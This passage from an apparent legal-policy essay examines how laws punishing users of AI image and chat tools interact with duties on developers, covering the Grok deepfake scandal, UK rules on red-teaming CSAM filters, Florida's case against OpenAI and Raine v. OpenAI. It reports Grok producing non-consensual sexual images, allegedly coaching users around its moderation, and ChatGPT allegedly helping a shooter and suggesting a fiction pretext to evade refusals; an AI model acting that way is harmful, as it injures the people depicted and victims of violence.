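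If punishing users delayed action on tools, the places that punished users earliest should have been the slowest to regulate tools. South Korea fits this pattern, but California doesn't. It let victims sue people who made sexual deepfakes from 2020, and a Californian city was the first of these authorities to sue the websites. Britain and the EU acted on tools within weeks of each other in 2026, although Britain had a user offence and the EU had no common one. Both were reacting at least partly to Grok, and a scandal that reaches every government at once can hide a smaller effect of the earlier laws. So the dates can rule out the strong claim that lawmakers lose interest in tools once they have punished users, but they can't rule out a delay of a year or so.

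The user offences clearly failed to hold back the material by themselves. It has been a crime in Britain to make or possess realistic fake child abuse images since the 1990s. Yet the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds such images and has them removed, received 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material between January and October 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024 (IWF, 2025). It found 3,443 AI videos in 2025, which the government describes as an increase of 26,385%. The percentage is so large because the 2024 figure, which works out at about 13, was tiny. The charity's counts also depend partly on where it looks, and much of the material comes from abroad, out of the reach of British police. But there is no sign in these numbers of a deterrent strong enough to make a developer's filter redundant, as the economic channel would require.

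### When the offence stops a developer from testing

Apart from any effect on blame, a criminal law can weaken safeguards by making them legally risky to test. Developers test a filter by having people try to get past it, which is called red-teaming. If a tester gets past a filter meant to block child abuse images, the tester has created an illegal image. British law has no exception for good motives in such a case, so the safest course for a company's lawyers is to forbid the test.

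Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, wrote in November 2025 that companies were "legally blocked" from testing what their models could produce, or took a serious legal risk if they did (Hanson, 2025, *Crime and Policing Bill*). As a result, developers could not tell when their safeguards failed. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, by the government's AI Security Institute, says that most companies had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods". For instance, a developer can check whether a model will draw a child and whether it will draw a naked adult, then guess whether it would combine them. The guess may be wrong in either direction, and it gives little indication of whether a particular filter would catch the result.

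Hanson's letter also covered intimate images of adults, where the obstacle is smaller. The offence of creating one applies only if the person shown did not consent, so a company can pay adults to let it test with their photographs, but nobody can give such consent for a child.

In Britain, section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the minister make regulations that give approved testers of AI tools a defence to the relevant offences. The government's original bill allowed ministers to authorise tests only for child abuse images, but Hanson's amendments extended the power to extreme pornography, intimate images of adults and material such as advice on grooming children. The tests may examine whether someone built a tool to produce illegal material, or whether a tool built for something else can produce it. The minister can attach conditions, charge fees, withdraw approval and make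 it an offence to break the rules. Ministers said the testers would include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, 2025).

Ministers have had the power to make regulations since June 29, 2026, but do not appear to have used it yet. Until they do, a British developer that runs such a test is in much the same legal position as when Hanson wrote his letter. There is reason for caution, because a test produces the images the law exists to suppress, and a leak would hurt children whose faces the model had learned. AISI says it will help design conditions that prevent leaks and protect the researchers who have to look at the results.

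The scheme permits testing but doesn't require it. The NSPCC, a British child protection charity, welcomed the scheme but wanted testing to be mandatory (Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*). While testing was illegal, no developer could be blamed for not knowing that its filter failed. Once authorisation is available, a developer that never applies is choosing not to know, and a court might consider that when deciding whether it took all reasonable steps. But voluntary testing still leaves room for moral hazard, because a company that worries more about what tests would reveal than about its filter can decline to apply.

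AISI concedes that tests on the original model can't fully prevent misuse once people download and change it. The Internet Watch Foundation found one anonymous web page with links to adapted models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims of abuse. A developer could have tested the original model thoroughly without finding this ability, because someone else added it afterwards.

US federal law has no equivalent of the British scheme. It offers a narrow defence to someone who possesses fewer than three child abuse images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. That may help a person who comes across an image by accident, but it doesn't help a company that needs thousands of attempts to measure how often its filter fails. The defence also covers only possession. Prosecutors would probably not charge an honest safety team, but a company has to rely on their discretion.

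In October 2026, a federal appeals court held in United States v. Anderegg that the First Amendment protects a person who keeps AI-generated child abuse images at home, provided that the images show no real person and never leave the house (Gullon-Scott, 2026, *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*). Judge John Lee, who wrote the opinion, seemed uneasy with the result and invited the Supreme Court to reconsider the precedents behind it. The protection comes from a 1969 decision about the privacy of the home, so a company could not rely on it if it generated the same images on its own servers to stop its model from producing them.

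## Grok in January 2026: blaming users, then changing the model

The Grok scandal helped push Britain and the EU to act on tools. It is easier to follow than most of the earlier cases because xAI, the company that made the chatbot, threatened its users first and changed its model 11 days later. xAI was Elon Musk's AI company and also owned the social network X. Michigan Public (2026) reported that it became SpaceXAI in July after a merger with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. It has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence.

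In August 2025 xAI gave Grok a "spicy mode" that could produce photorealistic nudity, and it later let users edit photographs, according to PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026). In December the editing feature reached X, where anyone could reply to a woman's photograph and ask the Grok account to put her in a bikini, and the account would post the result publicly. One woman says she posted a picture of herself fully clothed and found such a version on X the next day. It stayed up for three days, and she missed work trying to get it removed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*.

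### From the threat to the fix

| Date | Pressure on the company | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| December 31 | | Musk posts a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surge |
| January 2 | India demands changes within 72 hours | Grok's account admits "lapses in safeguards" |
| January 3 | | Musk threatens users who make illegal content |
| January 5 | Ofcom, the British regulator, contacts X | |
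| January 8 | European Commission orders X to keep its documents on Grok | |
| January 9 | Three US senators ask Apple and Google to drop X and Grok from their app stores | X limits the Grok account's image features to paying users |
| January 10–11 | Indonesia, then Malaysia, block Grok | |
| January 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| January 14 | California opens an investigation | X stops the Grok account from undressing real people |
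| January 15 | Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sues xAI | |

The January 2 admission is weaker evidence than it looks, because Grok's account posted it in reply to a user, so a language model wrote it. xAI answered reporters with an automatic message reading "Legacy Media Lies".

Musk wrote that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". Maruf (2026), in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*, dates the post that xAI later quoted in court to January 6, which would put it after Ofcom's first contact with the company. But X's safety account gave the same warning at the start of January, so the company probably chose this response before any British regulator contacted it.

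The January 9 limit left large gaps, since people who didn't pay could still use the separate Grok app and an editing button on X. New York's attorney general later joined other states in asking for safeguards that did more than put the pictures behind a paywall, according to Caribbean Life's *AG James targets xAI over troubling Grok content*.

On January 14 X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also said it would block everyone on X from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such pictures were illegal. It kept the paywall, saying that payment would help it hold abusers accountable. Payment records do make misuse easier to trace, but X adopted this safeguard only after people had made millions of pictures.

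### How much Grok produced

The New York Times counted 4.4 million images that Grok generated and posted over nine days, and at least 41% of them, or at least 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women, as the North Carolina Department of Justice noted. In the nine days before Musk's bikini post, Grok had posted about 300,000 images of any kind.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its study covered 11 days, although two states that sued in November put it at eight, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). The group extrapolated from a sample and counted people in swimwear as sexualized. It also didn't look at the prompts, so it couldn't separate altered photographs of real people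 from invented images. The number of illegal pictures must be smaller, perhaps much smaller, but nobody has published a good estimate.

The effect of the changes is less certain. The attorneys general of 35 states and territories wrote to xAI on January 23 that its measures "appear to have reduced" the number of sexualized images. Nobody seems to have repeated the large counts for February or later.

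Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok with photographs of themselves and one another. They asked it to sexualize the pictures and often told it that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests just after the January 14 announcement and with 29 of 43 at the end of the month. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused similar requests. Reuters found that the Grok account on X was no longer producing large numbers of these pictures, but that the chatbot still made them in private conversations. The test was small and did not measure how often people made such requests.

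So the public output fell, but the private chatbot improved only a little. Virginia and Oregon alleged in November that Grok could still make such images and gave users instructions for getting around its own moderation.

### What moved the company

Musk's threat to users did not stop the images. On January 5 and 6, after he had issued it, the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexualized or undressing images an hour from the Grok account. This may be partly because the threat covered only illegal content. A fake picture of a woman in a bikini, for example, isn't an intimate image under the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, and many American users therefore had little to fear from the threat.

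The paywall came next, before any country had blocked Grok, Ofcom had opened its formal investigation or St. Clair had sued, so none of those events can have caused it. But Ofcom and the European Commission had already approached X, and the British prime minister had refused to rule out a ban.

The changes of January 14 followed two national blocks and Ofcom's investigation. California announced its own investigation the same day, probably too late to have prompted measures that engineers had to build. Social Media Today concluded that X had backed down amid the threat of further bans. Malaysia lifted its block on January 23 and Indonesia on February 1, after X had given assurances, which fits that conclusion. A block immediately cuts a company off from users, while an Ofcom fine was at least months away. Still, three kinds of government pressure arrived within five days, and the dates can't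 show how much each contributed.

The case that other pressures prompted the changes is weaker. Apple and Google kept both apps in their stores, though either might have issued a private warning. No large advertiser boycott is known, and many advertisers had already left X after Musk bought it. St. Clair sued a day after the changes, but xAI must have expected lawsuits by then. In its later suit against a user, xAI complained that the misuse had exposed it "to significant legal risk and reputational damage", so it thought lawsuits could harm it.

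X's announcement also gives some support to the view that punishing users and requiring safeguards help each other. X promised to block bikini pictures of real people where they were illegal, and in many countries the law applies to the person who makes or shares them. Laws against users therefore in effect determined where X would block the pictures.

None of this explains why Grok had such weak safeguards to begin with. OpenAI and Google faced the same criminal law on users, and their models refused such requests. Virginia alleges that Musk saw sexual content as a way to win customers for a lagging product. If that is right, xAI had a commercial reason to keep safeguards weak, whether or not the law punished users. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

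### The chatbot gap in Britain

Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, mainly with social networks and search engines in mind. Its duties on illegal content therefore generally do not cover pictures that a chatbot makes without searching the web and shows to only one person, as Ofcom acknowledged in February. The duties could apply to a picture that the Grok account posted on X but not to one that the same model made from the same request in the Grok app and showed only to the person who asked.

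The act does separately require services that publish pornography to check that visitors are adults. Ofcom could therefore consider investigating xAI over whether children were able to see Grok's pornographic pictures, but not over whether the women in them had consented.

After the user offence took effect on February 6, people could be prosecuted for pictures they made in the Grok app, but the act did not require xAI to block those pictures. The Reuters results suggest that this difference mattered, since it was the private chatbot that kept producing such pictures, though not all of Reuters' testers were in Britain. Other laws still applied to xAI, including data protection law and, from June 29, the ban on tools made for producing intimate images.

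Ministers promised on February 16 to bring all chatbot providers under the illegal-content duties, according to Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm. The House of Lords went further on March 18, approving amendments that would have made it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content (RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026)). MPs rejected the proposal in April, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*. The government instead took a power to extend the Online Safety Act by regulation, telling MPs that this would remove "any ambiguity" over services like Grok (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026)).

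The gap is still open. On December 8 ministers began a seven-week consultation on how to use the power, and they plan to put regulations before Parliament in 2027 (UK government's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026)). Once the regulations apply, chatbot providers will have to assess the risk that their chatbots produce illegal material and then reduce it.

The user offence thus came into force a month after the scandal, while the matching duty on developers will follow more than a year after it. Parliament had already passed the user offence in 2025, so ministers only had to start it. The duty on developers still needed drafting, and the consultation covers image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. The gap is therefore not clear evidence of the political channel, in which lawmakers punish users and then lose interest in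 developers. The government's stated objection to the Lords' amendments was that it preferred regulation to criminal law, which doesn't imply that it thought punishing users was enough. But it promised regulation in February and can fairly be blamed for taking until December to consult on how to do it.

### Where the investigations and lawsuits stand

Ofcom's investigation of X has lasted almost 11 months without a provisional finding. In October, Ofcom set aside the questions about protecting children from pornography to concentrate on illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties*, 2026). It had found that some accounts could see age-restricted pornography without proving their age, and X fixed the problem as soon as Ofcom raised it. The flaw had little to do with Grok, but the fix is the clearest sign in the affair that a regulator can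 get X to change by pointing to a specific defect. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened its own investigation on February 3 and doesn't appear to have announced a result. It covers whether both X and xAI used people's personal data lawfully and whether Grok had adequate safeguards. Data protection law applies whether or not anyone shares a picture, so this investigation can cover the private chatbot, which Ofcom's can't.

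The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X on January 26 and had not decided it by December 3. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, and that X had classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it is part of X's service or closely tied to it. The EU's ban on nudification systems took effect the week she wrote, and she doubts that new rules will help if the Commission doesn't enforce the ones it has. Her doubt is fair, but the older rules apply to Grok only through X, while the ban applies directly to whoever supplies the model.

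California had given no public update on its investigation by November 23, when Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and its subsidiaries, according to Barmann (2026), *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) accuses the company of promoting X and Grok as safe while failing to prevent these images. Both states seek penalties, the return of illegal profits and court orders against the alleged practices, and Virginia seeks $2,500 for each willful violation of its consumer law. Like New Mexico's case against Meta, these suits rest partly on what the company told its customers, so it is harder for the company to defend itself by blaming users.

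Private plaintiffs have sued over several different failures:

- St. Clair says Grok altered real photographs of her, including some from her childhood, and that xAI didn't take the results down (Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026)).
- A proposed class action for women argues that xAI, unlike Google and OpenAI, didn't filter sexual and abusive material out of its training data. In late September a federal judge in California refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported.
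- Three Tennessee teenagers filed another class action in March. Their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser (2026) say the images came partly through other companies' apps that licensed xAI's technology, which the limits on X's Grok account would not have touched.
- A suit from August alleges that xAI reused Grok's abusive images to train it further (Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*).

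A claim in London's High Court also tests whether a developer is responsible for what its users make. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether xAI is liable for any of the pictures.

### Users as the company's defense

Musk's comparison with uploading matters legally because it treats xAI as the host of pictures that its own model draws. Ofcom was asking what X had done, but when reporters asked X about the investigation, X referred them to the statement about consequences for users, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On January 14 Musk added that Grok made images only at users' request, and he blamed any failures on "adversarial hacking" of its prompts.

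In July xAI sued Terry Harwood, a 67-year-old from South Carolina, for breaking its terms of service by making sexual images of adults and children with Grok. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, wrote that this was apparently the first suit by an AI company against a user over its own system's output, and that it supplies a defendant other than xAI. xAI alleges in its complaint that Harwood used misleading prompts to get around Grok's "built-in safeguards". By August xAI had also sued an Arkansas photographer who faces more than 200 criminal charges over images made with Grok (OECD, *Photographer Charged for Using Grok AI to Generate Child Abuse Material*, 2026).

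The case for such suits is reasonable, because Hay and Spier's residual liability also makes the user pay first. But it then makes the maker pay whatever the user can't, and few users could cover much of xAI's potential liability. The suits could reduce xAI's own share only if a court decided that the users' crimes were a superseding cause. That defense is weaker when the misuse was foreseeable, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General called the users' behavior "all too predictable". xAI had also advertised a spicy mode, so it would struggle to argue that it didn't foresee requests for nudity. The claim that Grok had built-in safeguards doesn't help much in Virginia and Oregon either, because both states say the company misled the public about those safeguards.

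The terms of service may help xAI more. They can't bind a schoolgirl who never used the tool, but many of the victims had X accounts and had posted their photographs there. xAI answered St. Clair's lawsuit by suing her in Texas, arguing that she had agreed to bring any claims there. Victims who posted their own pictures on X may therefore have to fight over where they can sue before a court considers what Grok did.

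xAI also points to its record of catching people. It told the Texas court that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the national center that handles child exploitation, leading to at least 244 arrests. That is far more than a token effort, though federal law requires companies to make such reports, and the families in the teenagers' class action say that xAI didn't report adequately. One of them alleges that a Wyoming woman's stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images.

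After Virginia and Oregon sued in November, the company said that individuals who try to make such material "should be prosecuted to the fullest extent of the law". In their January letter, the attorneys general had told xAI both to take action against the users and to make sure that Grok could no longer produce the images (Washington State Attorney General).

Harwood allegedly used Grok from December 8 to February 18, according to Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. If the dates are right, he continued for more than six weeks after Musk's threat and five weeks after X announced its new safeguards. Police arrested him in February, which may be why he stopped.

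## ChatGPT in court: Florida's investigation and the misuse defence

xAI would like prosecutors to concentrate on the people who misused Grok. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has spent 2026 pursuing both people who misuse AI and a company that makes it, so his state is a good place to check whether punishing users takes pressure off developers.

Florida has been severe with users. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that a judge sentenced one man to 135 years in prison for possessing child abuse images, and that another man faces 100 charges, 46 of them over AI-generated images. Only some of the first man's images were AI-generated, so his sentence may owe little to the use of AI. In March Governor Ron DeSantis signed HB 1159, which the office describes as raising the penalty for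 AI-generated child abuse material to a second-degree felony, punishable by up to 15 years in prison. When Florida first made such material a specific crime in 2024, it was a third-degree felony, punishable by up to five years.

In the same month, two bills that would have put duties on AI companies failed. One, which would have made operators of companion chatbots check users' ages, died in committee on March 13, according to the Florida Senate's page on *SB 1344* (2026). The other, which DeSantis wanted, would have let parents supervise their children's use of AI and made companies tell people when they were talking to a chatbot, according to Axios' *Inside Florida's push to regulate AI* (2026). Its House sponsor, Alex Rizo, told Tampa Bay 28 that it would not get a hearing because the speaker felt it wasn't needed.

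The political channel predicts this pattern, in which lawmakers raise penalties for users and leave companies alone. But the two subjects barely overlap, since rules on disclosure and parental supervision would do little about men who collect abuse images. The governor's bill also conflicted with an executive order from President Trump that called for only the federal government to regulate AI. DeSantis called a special session for late April to consider the bill again, and by then Uthmeier was investigating OpenAI.

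### The shooting at Florida State University

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba near the student union at Florida State University and wounded several others. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there, with murder and said they would seek the death penalty. He pleaded not guilty, and the court set his trial for October 19, 2026. Filings in his case put more than 200 AI messages into evidence, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*.

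Florida alleges that Ikner asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest and how many victims a shooting needed to get national attention. Minutes before the attack, the chatbot explained how to operate his pistol, according to the state's civil complaint.

Uthmeier announced an investigation of OpenAI on April 9, 2026 (Fabbro, 2026, *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*), and made it criminal later that month. "If ChatGPT were a person," he said, "it would be facing charges for murder." His theory rests on a Florida law that treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as equally guilty of it.

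OpenAI replied that ChatGPT was not responsible for the crime. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, said the chatbot had given factual answers that anyone could find in public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal. She added that OpenAI had contacted the police about the account after the shooting.

Newsday reported that Uthmeier, a Republican who was running for election that November, admitted his office was in "uncharted territory". His subpoena asked for OpenAI's policies on users who threaten others, its rules for reporting crimes to police, and lists of its managers and of everyone who worked on ChatGPT. He said he wanted to find out "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". The last phrase describes negligence, which would not make anyone an accomplice to murder.

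### Why a conviction would be hard

A person who gave Ikner the same answers would be guilty of murder only if that person wanted the shooting to happen. Florida judges tell juries that an accomplice must have had a "conscious intent" that the crime be done. A librarian who told Ikner when the student union was busy, or a gun shop assistant who explained the pistol, would be innocent without that intent.

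The law doesn't treat a chatbot as having intent, and a company's intent has to be that of someone who works there. Florida's complaint doesn't allege that anyone at OpenAI had read Ikner's messages before the shooting.

Just Security draws three tests of intent from the Backpage and FedEx prosecutions. Jurors would look at how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and whether the company had shaped its business around crime. The first test is a problem for OpenAI because the answers dealt with a particular building and a particular gun, although a model wrote them, whereas Backpage's own staff rewrote the prostitution ads. The other two tests favour OpenAI, which offers everyone the same service and doesn't rely on shooters for its revenue. The Supreme Court took a similar view in 2023, when victims of terrorism sought damages from Twitter. It held that a company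 doesn't aid an attack by offering its ordinary services to people who misuse them, even if it knows that some do.

Prosecutors could instead charge manslaughter, which in Florida includes killing someone through "culpable negligence", meaning reckless disregard for human life. Prosecutors in Miami brought that charge against a company in 1999, when they accused SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, of murder and manslaughter over an airliner crash that killed 110 people. The company eventually pleaded no contest to mishandling hazardous waste, and the state dropped the homicide charges.

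Whether OpenAI was reckless would depend on how specific a warning it had. Just Security describes two prosecutions with different outcomes. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. Prosecutors said executives knew about the flaw and kept it to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. In California, a jury convicted Marjorie Knoller after her dogs killed a neighbour. Knoller had seen about 30 incidents in which the dogs got out of control or threatened people and other dogs, but she still walked them through her building without muzzles.

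The warnings OpenAI had by April 2025 were much more general than Knoller's. Florida relies on the 2023 GPT-4 technical report, in which OpenAI acknowledged that the model might respond to unsafe requests by "giving advice on committing crimes". The state treats this as proof that the company knew of the danger and ignored it, though the report also describes OpenAI's efforts to reduce the problem.

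Florida also lists other violent incidents involving ChatGPT, but most of them happened after the shooting. The main exception is the January 2025 case of a man who used ChatGPT while planning to blow up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. A developer that ignored all these incidents today would look more reckless than OpenAI did when Ikner allegedly opened fire.

The shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an attacker killed eight people in February 2026, would be a better test of what a company knew. OpenAI had banned the alleged shooter's account months earlier, after its systems flagged posts about gun violence. According to Michigan Public, the Wall Street Journal reported that some employees were alarmed enough to consider telling the police, but the company decided not to. Such knowledge about a particular person could support a claim of negligence and perhaps of recklessness,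 but not of aiding murder, because employees who consider calling the police don't want the crime to happen.

The shooter's own crime affects each theory differently.

| Theory | What someone must prove about OpenAI | Effect of the shooter's crime |
|---|---|---|
| Aiding murder | A conscious intent that the shooting happen | No defence, since there must be a crime to aid |
| Manslaughter | Reckless disregard for human life | May cut off the company's responsibility |
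| Negligence (civil) | Lack of reasonable care that helped cause the deaths | Cuts off responsibility only if the crime was unforeseeable |
| Deceptive trade practices (civil) | Misleading claims about safety | Mostly irrelevant |

The two criminal theories also require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while the civil ones require only that the claim be more likely true than not. So Uthmeier could easily fail to convict OpenAI and still win damages using the same chat logs as evidence.

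### The civil suits in Florida

Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued both OpenAI and Ikner in federal court in May 2026. She argues that ChatGPT should have had guardrails to alert someone when police might need to investigate a specific plan to hurt people, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. A second federal suit over injuries from the shooting followed in July.

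OpenAI's point that the information was public is a fair answer to the claim that ChatGPT's replies made the attack possible, but a weaker one to Joshi's claim about guardrails, because someone who uses a library to look up opening hours leaves no record linking those hours to questions about victims and guns. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) doubts that even the whole record should have caused alarm, because most people who think about suicide don't become mass shooters, and someone who is afraid of school shootings might well ask what would happen after one.

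To see how hard this is, suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and ten of them are planning a shooting. A monitor that wrongly flags only one innocent user in 100,000 would flag 5,000 innocent people to find the ten. Human reviewers could cut that number, as they apparently did with the Tumbler Ridge account, but then the outcome depends on what the reviewers do. American law also rarely requires anyone to report a stranger's plans to the police, so Joshi may have to persuade a court to recognise a new duty.

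If she does, Florida law may be more favourable to her than the worked example, in which a jury puts 60% of the fault on the user. In 1997, in a case about a shooting in a shop's car park, the Florida Supreme Court held that a negligent company can't reduce what it owes by assigning part of the fault to a criminal whose attack it should have foreseen. The legislature changed the rule for property owners in 2023, but the change doesn't mention makers of products. If courts apply the older rule to chatbots, a developer that should have foreseen the user's crime couldn't use the user's guilt to reduce what it owes.

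OpenAI has also argued that the First Amendment protects it. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported that Joshi told the court in the autumn that it doesn't, and no ruling appears to have followed. Another federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, rejected a similar argument in May 2025, in Megan Garcia's suit against the developers of Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide. Conway declined, for the time being, to dismiss most of the claims, according to Payne (2025), in *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*. The companies agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

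The state's own suit, which Uthmeier filed on June 1, covers addiction, suicide and false tax advice as well as murder. It accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of unfair and deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design and creating a public nuisance. Florida wants up to $10,000 for each willful violation of its consumer law. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September, Mealey's reported in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

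Florida's design claim is vague about violence. The state proposes that OpenAI build ChatGPT "without the harm-causing features" and listen to its own safety scientists, but it doesn't specify what would have stopped Ikner. Josh Adames's parents, by contrast, could point to a $10 part that Beretta already fitted to pistols for other customers. Florida's complaint is more specific about children, faulting OpenAI for not verifying ages and for making parental controls optional.

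On September 28 Uthmeier asked the court to stop OpenAI and Altman from developing new models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. According to Walker and Lotz's summary in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (2026), he argues that the company can't properly regulate its own technology. The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the request. More than seven months after opening the criminal investigation, Uthmeier doesn't appear to have charged OpenAI with any crime.

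### A new crime for companies

In September Uthmeier also proposed changing the criminal law to make companies that own, control or distribute an AI product liable when it takes part in a crime. The proposal targets those with "practical control" over design, training, deployment or safety settings, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. A convicted company could face fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor or suspension of its business in the state.

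Nobody had drafted the bill when Uthmeier announced it, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026), and the legislature won't consider it before its March session unless the governor calls a special one. The most important detail, what a company must have known or intended, is therefore still missing. If prosecutors still had to prove intent, the law would add little to the one Uthmeier is already using. If they didn't, a developer could be guilty because a user got around a good filter.

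One possible middle course is to punish companies that ignore weaknesses they know about. *Florida AG Proposes Criminal Liability for AI Chatbots That Aid Crimes* (Nair, 2026) reports that the proposal includes liability for failing to fix known loopholes. The article appears to be machine-written, and the fuller news reports of the announcement don't mention this provision, so the article may be wrong. Such a standard has some appeal because it would cover a company whose staff had seen a flaw and left it unfixed. But, as with Britain's voluntary testing scheme, a company could protect itself by not looking for flaws.

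### Raine v. OpenAI

OpenAI made its fullest argument about misuse in a California case. Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the chatbot offered to write his suicide note and, when he said he wanted to leave a sign so that someone would stop him, urged him not to.

In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI argued that the harm, to the extent it had any cause, resulted "in whole or in part" from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". It cited its terms, which barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safety measures. It also said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had thought about suicide long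 before he used it. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had designed it to behave.

Defendants usually plead every defence they might want later because they can lose any they leave out. The sentence about misuse may therefore matter less at trial than it did in the headlines. It also combines two arguments. One is that the user broke the terms, which is a breach of contract, though California lets minors disown most contracts. The other is misuse, which in product law means using a product in a way its maker could not reasonably have foreseen. OpenAI's terms are poor evidence of misuse in this sense, because a company that bans a use has evidently foreseen it.

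OpenAI's argument about the safety measures is better, because Adam sometimes got past ChatGPT's refusals by saying he was writing a story, and no developer can detect every lie. His parents reply that ChatGPT had suggested that excuse to him. A jury that believes them would struggle to find the trick unforeseeable.

No court appears to have ruled on the misuse defence in the Raine case, and a ruling for OpenAI would have little bearing on claims over victims like Chabba. Adam was both the user and the person harmed, and California juries can reduce damages in proportion to a victim's own fault. Chabba was neither a user nor at fault, so in his widow's case the company can argue only that Ikner's crime was a superseding cause. OpenAI has no federal statute like the one that makes this argument automatic for gun makers.

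### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after Adam's parents sued. In January 2026 it began using people's ChatGPT activity to estimate which users are under 18. The suit very likely sped up the controls, though OpenAI must have been working on something similar already. The Federal Trade Commission had also begun asking chatbot companies about children that September. Florida objects that the controls work only if a child's account is linked to a parent's, and that even then parents get alerts only in limited situations.

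After the Tumbler Ridge shooting and reports that its employees had considered calling the police, OpenAI said it would strengthen its procedure for referring accounts to law enforcement. In April 2026, with Florida's criminal investigation under way, it published a "commitment to community safety", promising to act on serious risks while balancing privacy and civil liberties. This is much vaguer than a promise to add a filter or an age check.

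The prosecution of users can't explain most of this, because Adam had committed no crime and the Tumbler Ridge attacker died at the scene. Florida did charge Ikner within weeks of the shooting, and OpenAI knew of his account, yet a year passed before the company came under serious legal pressure over it. A defender of the moral hazard claim could say the murder case gave everyone else a reason to treat the matter as closed.

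But the pressure on OpenAI also began with the murder case. Prosecutors opened their investigation of the company after reading Ikner's messages, which they might never have had a reason to collect without a defendant to try. Similarly, Poland's prosecutors learned how Pegasus worked by investigating the officials who had used it.

Uthmeier has subpoenaed every version of OpenAI's policies on threats and police referrals from March 2024 to April 2026, with the date of each change. Those dates could settle part of the question, because they would show whether OpenAI revised its rules after Ikner's arrest, when only the user faced legal scrutiny, or waited until it faced scrutiny itself.

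## Bills that would shield AI developers or make them pay

Twenty days before Uthmeier announced his investigation of OpenAI, the White House asked Congress to stop states from taking similar action. One item in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on March 20, says that states should not be able to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models".

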